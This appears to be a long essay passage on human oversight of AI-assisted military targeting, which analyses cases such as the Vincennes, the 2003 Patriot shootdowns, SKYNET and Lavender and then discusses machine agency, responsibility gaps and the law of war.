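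Whether the guard has enough time depends on how long a real check would take. Ten seconds is enough to recognise the watchman's face but not to find out whether a stranger has permission to be there. The guard can realistically refuse to fire if he can do so without breaking his orders, losing his job or believing he is about to die.

There is also a way to test a large number of approvals at once. Suppose a fraction $e$ of the machine's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers approve a fraction $a_w$ of the wrong ones and $a_r$ of the right ones. The share of approved strikes that are wrong is

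$$\frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

If reviewers approve wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, then $a_w = a_r$ and the error rate among approved strikes is $e$, the same as if nobody had checked. With $e = 0.1$, reviewers who approve 98% of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones would cut that rate from 10% to about 5%. An army that wanted to show its reviewers make a difference could therefore publish how often they reject wrong recommendations.

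### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship had Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers and displays. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that the sensor data it collected was accurate. The most important mistakes came from people:

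- The crew began by treating the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then detected a military identification signal and announced an F-14 fighter. The airliner was not sending that signal. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the range of the airfield, so it may have picked up another aircraft.
- One officer suggested that it could be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat centre questioned the F-14 label.
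- In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, an officer reported that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The investigators could not explain the error.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry doesn't support that description. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that identification was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew misread correct altitude data rather than overruling a correct identification.

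Captain Will Rogers therefore knew less than his ship's computers had recorded. He was in a gun battle and had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the possible threat. The aircraft was flying towards him and had not answered repeated warnings. The display did not show directly whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe recommended looking into adding that information.

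Rogers was under no pressure from Aegis to shoot and could have held fire. But he had reason to fear waiting. Two missiles had hit the USS Stark 14 months earlier while its defensive gun was on standby, and the Navy had since made clear that commanders need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". On that assumption, the crew needed evidence to justify holding fire, and they got very little in the few minutes they had.

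Crowe judged that neither the F-14 label nor the altitude error was likely to have been decisive. He may be right about the label, since the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" without it. But he had a stake in the question. He had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation contradicted him on all three points. Crowe and the defence secretary said the mistakes did not amount to negligence, and the Navy disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

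The machine's part in the decision was small. Rogers decided to shoot down an aircraft knowing his information was incomplete, and the false information came mainly from his crew.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fifteen years later, the false information came from a computer. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how it happened.

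Patriot's computer classified incoming objects partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, were very broad because they were based on many different missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired.

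The Tornado's transponder, which should have replied, had a fault, probably a power failure, that the airmen did not know about. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had little information about other aircraft in the area.

Patriot already used the lack of a reply to the query as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were largely confirming the computer's classification with evidence that had helped produce it.

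The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and "trust the Patriot system", and the training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a unit that had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before.

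Nobody forced the crew to fire, but refusing was hardly realistic because they believed a missile was about to hit them, and everything they had learned favoured firing. They followed the rules of engagement. The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including those rules, the crew's training and the computer's criteria.

The soldiers decided to fire at what they believed was a missile. People who were not there had chosen the criteria that classified a friendly aircraft as one. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of people who each have only half of what control requires. The query was also the closest thing Patriot had to a built-in rule against shooting friendly aircraft, and it protected only those that answered.

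Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The AI Incident Database, which reprints that article, lists his death as a misclassification followed by an approval to fire. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents partly to errors in Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default.

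### SKYNET and the mathematics of rare targets

Air-defence crews approve shots at objects that seem to be attacking them. A decision-support system that lists people as suspects can run for months without an emergency, which ought to make its lists much easier to check.

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. It became public in 2015, when The Intercept published classified slides leaked by Edward Snowden. The records showed who called whom, when and from where, and a machine-learning program compared each phone's travel and call patterns with those of known couriers. The technology site Ars Technica analysed the slides in 2016 and reported that the programme covered 55 million phone users.

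The slides gave a false alarm rate of 0.008% for the best version, at a setting where it missed half of the real couriers. That sounds extremely accurate, but it applies to a huge number of people:

$$55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00008 = 4{,}400$$

An earlier version, with a false alarm rate of 0.18%, would have flagged 99,000 innocent people. Ars Technica also applied the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population, which gives about 15,000, but 4,400 is the figure for the phones that the NSA reportedly scanned.

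The chance that someone on the list is a courier depends on how many couriers there are. Suppose there were 1,000 among the 55 million, a number invented for the example. The program would flag 500 of them and 4,400 innocent people, so about one flagged person in ten would be a courier. With 100 couriers, about one in ninety would be. An official who read "false alarm rate: 0.008%" next to a name might easily conclude that the person was almost certainly guilty.

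Even the 0.008% false alarm rate is unreliable. According to Ars Technica, the NSA tested the program on 100,000 randomly chosen people and seven known couriers. The rate therefore represents only eight false alarms, and another sample could easily have produced four or fifteen. The statistician Patrick Ball also criticised the test for using some of the same data for training and evaluation, which tends to make a program look more accurate than it is.

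Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, was one of the highest-scoring people in the slides. He travelled to interview militants. The program had apparently relied on a pattern that couriers and reporters share, much as the wolf classifier had relied on snow.

Ars Technica's headline went well beyond the evidence in suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. The slides describe a search for couriers, whom an intelligence agency might prefer to follow because they could lead it to their superiors. No public evidence shows that anyone died because of a SKYNET score, or what checks came between a score and any further action. The case is better evidence that human approval would mean little if the person giving it saw only the score.

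### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army has used two systems of this kind in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender focuses on people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel had produced 100 in a day.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and early in the war had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then allowed officers to treat the list much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly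 to confirm that the target was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval".

The army rejected this account. The two versions differ on almost every point that matters for judging the approvals.

| | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people and marks suspected militants | Cross-references intelligence sources in a database |
| Status of the names | Close to an approved target list | Not a list of people whom the army may attack |
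| Human review | Often about 20 seconds | An independent examination by an analyst |

The army also said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about seconds of review were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But they treat the controversy as outside their paper's scope and do not examine the officers' testimony.

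The accounts are partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination while overworked officers skip it, and practice may have varied between units or months. Six people who used the system are a serious source, but they were anonymous, and their accounts cannot show how common the 20-second checks were. The army has records that could settle this, including how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected, but it has not published them.

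If the officers' figures are right, the review could hardly have worked. A list of 37,000 names with an error rate of 10% contains 3,700 mistakes. Checking that a target is a man catches women listed by mistake, but it does not protect a male civil defence worker or a man who has inherited a militant's phone. Reviewers would approve those names as readily as correct ones.

Time pressure doesn't justify such a short check. At 20 seconds a name, one person could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour a name, a team of 100 would need about 23 days. Some suspects might have moved in the meantime, but that pressure is very different from having to respond to a missile a minute away.

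An officer could probably have refused a single name, since the officers described demands for more targets but did not mention punishment for rejecting one. They also said the army permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, people had already made some of the most important choices before an officer opened a file, because Lavender could not have set that limit or decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable.

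Kahn and colleagues trace responsibility for the mistakes mainly to the commanders who set the threshold. That meets the tracing condition if the commanders understood how many mistakes the error rate would produce on a list that long. But it doesn't mean that the officer made a considered decision in 20 seconds about the man named on the screen.

The army has described the Gospel's goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is reassuring if the person made the identification without seeing the recommendation. If they saw the recommendation first, a match could equally mean that they accepted it without checking.

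### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly outside the military. Horowitz and Kahn tested it on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in training.

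People with a little background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. This is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because changing an answer is the right response to good advice.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. They also separated good advice from bad. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser was thoroughly tested, a difference not seen among the public.

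These rates understate how persuasive the bad advice was, because it could mislead only people whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the public was right 52% of the time, little better than guessing, and the cadets 77%. If their first answers were roughly as accurate after practice, the bad advice led about 35% of the members of the public who were initially right to change their answer, and about 11% of the cadets who were.

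Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier AI rounds, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, and participants would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice to reach 45%. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

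The comparison with the cadets is encouraging, and the paper describes the study as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. But the cadets were students doing a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas the Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first, and Lavender's reviewers reportedly started from a name the software had already marked. It may therefore help to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, at least when there is time.

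Reliable software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The Patriot crew's case fits rather well with another point Kahn and colleagues make, that mistakes belong to the organisation and are not operator bias if an army's procedures tell operators to trust a system more than it deserves.

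### American policy and the April 2026 doctrine

The Pentagon says "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes this as current practice, in which a person initiates actions. It also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

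One statement describes the present and the other a possible future, so they don't contradict each other. The word "critical" also leaves the Pentagon room to decide which decisions need a person. But the doctrine does envisage moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon has used in its operations against Iran, fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that humans should make the final decision to use force.

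AI has sped up targeting even with a person in the loop. The US military's Maven Smart System analyses images and other data to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, in exercises and operations before 2026, an American unit using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

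Faster work doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. If 20 people share 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, each recommendation gets almost ten minutes. That could be enough to confirm a missile launcher in open desert, but probably not to establish who is now using a building in a city. Software could also give reviewers better information. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

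If AI initiated actions, the reviewer would have to notice a mistake and intervene in time, which the safety driver in Tempe failed to do. A person in the loop, by contrast, has to be persuaded to approve an action before it goes ahead. Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure failures to act without a prompt, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

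## Whether a machine can be the one that breaks the rule

When a drone hits a bakery van that no person chose as a target, the drone may seem to have made the decision itself. Many philosophers and lawyers reply that a weapon is a tool and can no more break a rule than a hammer can. Others think that a machine that picks out a person and shoots has done what the rule forbids, whether or not it understands anything.

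### The tool argument

The argument that weapons cannot violate anything runs as follows:

1. Only an agent, meaning something that can act, can break a rule.
2. To break a rule, an agent must be able to grasp it and act on it.
3. No weapon can do this.
4. So a weapon never breaks a rule, and the violator is whoever built it, launched it or ordered its use.

The philosopher Kenneth Himma explains the ideas behind the first two steps in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. A dog acts, unlike a tree growing leaves, but it is not accountable for what it does. Himma says an accountable agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires the ability to form moral concepts, grasp basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly to clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. Himma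 thinks it is reasonable to believe that all of this requires consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for something that can feel pride or shame.

One objection to the first premise is that things that cannot act often violate standards. A toy with lead in its paint violates a safety standard, for example, and Asimov's law is similarly worded as a standard for robots. But an inspector who finds the lead fines the manufacturer. The objection therefore shows that something other than an agent can violate a rule that forbids an outcome, and perhaps a rule built into it, but not that it can break a rule by choice.

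The second premise depends on what "grasp" means. A chess program that moved a bishop straight up the board would break the rules of chess without understanding them. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), notes that chess programs play well without consciousness or free will because they receive the right information and process it well. He sees no obvious reason why ethics should be different. Defenders of the premise can answer that chess rules concern only the board, while many rules about harm, including Asimov's revised law, concern what someone knew or intended. That is a good reply if knowing requires consciousness. But the third depot gate registered the watchman and predicted that it would hit him, which is arguably enough knowledge to break a rule.

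The third premise seems true of every weapon described so far. As far as anyone has reported, nothing in Phalanx, Harpy or the Russian drones represents a rule against harming people. But future weapons could be engineered differently. Large language models can already explain why a soldier may not shoot a prisoner and identify which facts would change the answer. If someone connected such a model to a gun, the model might pass outward tests of all the abilities on Himma's list. The premise would then depend almost entirely on the claim that the model is not conscious.

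Even if all three premises are true, they establish only half of the conclusion, that the weapon did not break the rule. They do not show that a person broke it, because someone can be killed without anyone having done wrong, as when a rockfall kills a hiker.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's classification helps show how much the two sides disagree about. He uses the word "agent" broadly and sorts machines by the role ethics plays in what they do.

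| Kind | What it requires | Moor's example | A case from weapons or cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | A land mine |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | The Uber car in Tempe |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies ethical principles to varied situations and resolves conflicts between them | Asimov's robots | None known |
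| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None known |

These kinds match the three senses of "violate" fairly closely. Anything with an ethical impact can cause a forbidden outcome. Only a machine designed with a safety rule can breach a built-in rule. A breach by choice requires at least an explicit ethical agent and, on Himma's view, a full one.

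A machine's effects can also go from good to bad without any change to the machine. Moor imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. It does useful work until 2000, then causes trouble because it treats later dates as earlier ones. Similarly, a drone that hits only tanks in an empty desert might hit buses in a town while running the same software.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist, writes in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* that the step from ethical impact to implicit ethics is small, the step from there to explicit ethics is much bigger, and a "huge gulf" separates explicit ethics from full agency. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to Moor's scale, arguing that its weaker "agents" are not agents at all. If that is right, calling a land mine an ethical impact agent means only that it affects people.

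### Judging agency by function

The opposing argument starts from what a system does:

1. Something is an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on them. It can have these features to a greater or lesser degree.
2. An agent does not need an inner life to break a rule, as companies show when they break the law.
3. If a rule forbids an act, an agent that performs the act breaks the rule.
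4. Some weapons can detect a person, select that person as a target and strike.
5. So when such a weapon strikes someone, it breaks a rule against harming people.

An influential version comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They separate the question of whether something is a source of good or evil from the question of whether it is responsible, and they call the result "mind-less morality". An agent, for them, responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. They treat morality as a threshold on something observable. In symbols, if $h(a)$ is the measured harm from an action $a$ and $L$ is the limit, an agent is good if

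$$h(a) \le L \quad \text{for every action } a$$

and evil if any action exceeds the limit. If $h$ counts the people an action injures and $L$ is zero, this is simply the injury clause.

Most of the weapons in the earlier cases fail this test of agency. Phalanx responds to approaching objects, and its search antenna turns whether or not anything is there, but the gun cannot rewrite its own firing rules. A drone whose classifier finished learning before take-off can't rewrite its rules either. A drone swarm that retrains its models on the day's pictures comes closer to passing, if the swarm and its update system count as one machine.

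Whether it counts also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Someone who sees only the swarm's behaviour would see it attack different things after an update, and could reasonably say that it had changed its rules. An engineer who can read the training program sees one fixed procedure that turns new pictures into new weights. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply that uses the same method, emphasises the differences between machines and human moral agents that appear at the designer's level, where the designer's responsibility is much harder to overlook. Brey (2014) proposes, as a compromise, that technology can be a "moral factor", something that shapes whether people come to harm, without being a moral agent.

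*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets a different standard for agency, which does not require a machine to change its own rules. An intentional agent, on this standard, has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A drone searching for trucks qualifies on a generous reading, because its classifier represents a truck ahead, its target list works as a goal, and it acts on both by diving at the truck.

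List's best evidence that agency does not require a human mind comes from organisations. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as having goals, and he argues that if we need a property to explain something, we have provisional grounds for thinking that the property is real. This supports treating a drone as an agent only if we need to mention goals to explain what it does. We don't need to for Phalanx, since a few limits on speed and heading are enough to explain its behaviour. For a neural network with millions of weights, "it is looking for trucks" may be the only explanation that anyone can use.

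But even ordinary software can usefully be described as having goals. Moor points out that we also explain a word processor's behavior by saying that it believes we have misspelled a word and wants to correct it. If a drone is an agent only in the sense that a word processor is, we learn very little about whether it has broken a rule by calling it an agent.

List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make and respond to judgements about right and wrong, has the information it needs to make them, and controls which option it takes. Well-run companies can meet these conditions because they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can argue with them. A drone searching for targets has nothing comparable. The comparison with companies therefore undermines the claim that only a being with an inner life could break a rule, but it gives little support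 to the claim that today's weapons choose to break one.

The functional argument also applies only if the weapon selected a person. The Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly looking for objects, so it would not qualify. The test near Bakhmut would fit better if the drones picked out the two soldiers and not just the truck. The Kargu-2 would also fit better if crews in Libya let it attack unsupervised, because Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) as designed to select and attack human targets.

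The tracking condition for meaningful human control, applied to the machine alone, suggests a test of whether it "could have decided otherwise". The test is whether the machine behaves differently when a fact that matters to the rule changes. If a crowd had been standing beside the propane tanks, a soldier could have held fire for their sake, but nothing reported about the Russian software suggests that it would have turned away.

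### The responsibility gap

If the machine is not responsible, and the people around it could not foresee or control what it did, there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be morally responsible for it. He thought society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

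The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error and knows that they want to surrender. It has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or a wish to frighten other soldiers. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

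- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** accepted a risk, as an officer does when firing long-range artillery that may land off target. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to blame the commander.
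- **The machine** would have to be something we could punish. Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering, of a kind that would make us feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. Docking its wages or damaging its parts would not be enough.

He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. The victims' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He thinks anti-personnel mines already fail this requirement, since nobody who lays one takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

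Sparrow's argument is about future machines. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that can go astray, and that the commander therefore remains responsible. His argument does not show that nobody is responsible for a strike by Harpy or a Molniya drone.

Critics have also questioned whether the machine he imagines makes sense. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that the case against such weapons rests on an incoherent idea of what they are. The objection can be put as a dilemma. If the aircraft really understood the surrender and bombed the soldiers out of revenge, it seems we could blame it, but if it only executed a program that produced this result, the people who made and used it are responsible.

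Sparrow answers that child soldiers already fall between these two possibilities. They make decisions that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a way to assign blame. We can blame adults for sending children into combat, even if those adults could not predict each killing. An officer who deploys a machine that nobody can control has arguably done something similar.

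### How wide the gap is

List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which can be applied to particular cases. A gap exists if a machine with only minimal agency does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

By this definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a machine does something for which we would blame a soldier, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it. Suppose a searching drone mistakes the bakery van for a missile launcher and destroys it. If the van was under camouflage netting and a careful soldier would have made the same mistake, the strike is a tragic accident and leaves no gap, because nobody would have blamed the soldier. If the van had "BAKERY" painted on its side in large letters, a soldier who fired at it would be to blame.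 But an officer who sent a drone that cannot read into a town full of delivery vans was probably careless, and if so, the officer is responsible and there is still no gap.

Such cases may be rarer than Matthias thought. List argues that unpredictability alone does not excuse makers and operators, which seems right, because deciding to use something unpredictable can itself be reckless. But he still expects some gaps in responsibility, since a machine may cause harm even when everyone involved was careful.

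Several writers propose ways to fill these responsibility gaps. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command already does so, because it assigns responsibility at every level. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would reduce the unfairness that worries Sparrow, since that person would have agreed to take the blame. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. The victims' relatives would know whom to hold to account, but they might still get no explanation of why the machine fired.

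List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. As a fallback, he suggests strict liability, which makes owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. He wants to stop people from escaping blame by claiming "the algorithm did it". Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality.

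Strict liability might work for driverless cars, but it fits war badly. Peter Asaro points out in Davey's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016) that the US military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but someone wrongly targeted by a weapon has "no real legal recourse". He also thinks commanders feel less responsible as their weapons become less predictable.

### What the law says

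International lawyers often deny that there is a gap in accountability. Nasu writes that military commanders are "always accountable" for the weapons they use, including those that operate without supervision. States must ensure respect for the law of war, which already prohibits using a weapon that cannot comply with it. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that governments in the Geneva talks took a similar position in December 2021, when they reaffirmed 2019 principles that humans must bear responsibility for the use of these weapons at all times.

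Someone can be accountable without being guilty of a crime. Davey notes that prosecutors in a war crimes case have to prove intention. An officer who carefully deployed a drone that then killed civilians may not have intended to kill them.

*Command Responsibility* (2021), a law article, uses the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for meaningful human control. It refers to commanders' duty under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to take the necessary steps to prevent violations by their subordinates. But if the tool argument is right, a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime for its commander to prevent. A prosecutor would then have to show what the commander personally did wrong, such as launching the drone while knowing that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. One could extend the doctrine to machines by analogy, but this would mean treating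 the machine as able to commit a violation, which contradicts the tool argument.

The legal rule that commanders are always accountable therefore does not refute Sparrow. He agrees that armies can make the commander answer for everything, but he objects that this may be unfair to a commander who could not control the machine.

### Finding the responsible person

The tool argument ends with "whoever built it, launched it or ordered its use", which doesn't settle which of these people is responsible. List distinguishes three roles that can make people responsible for what a machine does: operating it, authorising its use and designing it. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct, different people filled each role.

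| Role | At Zaporizhzhia | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | The crew who programmed the route and launched the drone | Knowing that it would attack a petrol station beside people's homes |
| Authorising | The officers who approved such attacks | Approving civilian targets, or failing to take precautions |
| Designing | The people who built the drone and trained its software | Training it to attack civilian objects, or hiding its faults from the crew |

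More than one of these groups could be responsible, and one group's responsibility does not cancel another's. A crew who believed the station was supplying military vehicles would be in a different position from officers who knew it was not. Blaming "the Russians" is enough for some purposes, such as a compensation claim against the state, but a criminal court would need names and evidence of what each person knew.

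The difficulty of assigning blame is older than AI. Almost 200 people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but List reports that the law held no one responsible to an extent that matched the disaster. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI responsibility gap reduces to this problem of many people each contributing a little. The Tornado shootdown supports his view because it had eight contributory factors, and most of the difficulty would remain even if no computer had classified targets for the Patriot battery.

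### The First Law and the law of war

A machine that broke the First Law might not have done anything wrong, because the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters and the First Law makes no exception for military necessity. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes the central rule of Additional Protocol I, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. *Out of the loop*, an article on the law of autonomous weapons, describes the law of war as an attempt to balance military necessity against humanity.

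The two standards disagree in both directions.

| Act | Injury clause of the First Law | Law of war |
|---|---|---|
| Killing an enemy soldier who is fighting | Forbids | Permits |
| Killing a soldier who has surrendered | Forbids | Forbids |
| Deliberately killing a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting | Forbids | Forbids |
| Killing a civilian as a side effect of a lawful attack | Forbids | Permits if the expected harm is not excessive and the attacker took feasible precautions |
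| Destroying an empty school for no military reason | Permits | Forbids |

An anti-personnel weapon that obeyed the First Law would be useless, which is a serious objection to using Asimov's wording to test whether a weapon has misbehaved. A drone that kills two soldiers at the front breaks the injury clause, but the soldiers may have been lawful targets. The objection is weaker for weapons that shoot at objects. When Phalanx destroys an incoming missile, it injures nobody and protects the crew, so it satisfies both the injury and inaction clauses.

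One can also defend a version of the First Law that applies only to machines, under which people might be allowed to kill in war but machines would not be allowed to choose whom to kill. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people comes close to this. Anews reports that the ICRC repeated the proposal in November 2026. The ban would bind governments, so a government that fielded such a weapon would be the violator, even if the weapon worked perfectly.

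Nasu doubts that a separate standard is justified. He asks why a weapon that selects lawful targets accurately is less humane than artillery that hits everyone in an area. That is a fair question to ask people who object mainly to civilian deaths, but it doesn't answer Sparrow, who thinks enemy soldiers are also owed someone who takes responsibility for the decision to kill them.

The law of war protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, so recognising an enemy uniform is not enough to justify an attack. Nasu notes that a machine might detect that a fighter has dropped a weapon, but could struggle to recognise one who is unconscious or unable to let go of it. Using a drone while knowing that it cannot spare such people may amount to an illegal order to give no quarter. If so, the commander breaks the rule by deploying the drone, before it finds anyone.

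### Machines that refuse orders

Moor illustrates a machine with ethical laws using Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even when ordered to. A weapon that follows the law of war would obey some orders to kill, but it might refuse an order to fire on prisoners. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse such an order, and since the Nuremberg trials a superior's order has not been a reliable excuse for a war crime.

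*Programmed to Obey* (2025) describes the claim by supporters of autonomous weapons that these weapons could cause less harm to civilians than weapons that people operate. One way to achieve this would be a machine that refused unlawful orders. It might presume that people are protected unless the available information shows otherwise, and decline to fire when the evidence fell short. The US Department of Defense now describes this legal presumption in its Law of War Manual.

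A refusal can mean very little by itself. A jammed gun also doesn't fire. Blocking a direction on a Phalanx mount stops it from shooting at a friendly ship, though the mount doesn't understand what a ship is. The Asimov Box would reject a dangerous command without receiving the user's words. The last two refusals show that an engineer anticipated a danger.

Testers could give the weapon's software simulated orders and change one detail at a time. If it refuses to fire on a column of soldiers carrying a white flag, they could replace the flag with raised hands, then with a pile of discarded rifles, then with soldiers too badly wounded to move. They could also put a white sheet over an ammunition lorry. Software that had only learned to avoid white cloth would fire on the wounded men and spare the lorry. If the software got every case right and could explain which fact made the difference,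 there would be much stronger reason to think it was applying a rule about surrender. Moor similarly recommends judging a robot's ethical competence partly by the justifications it gives.

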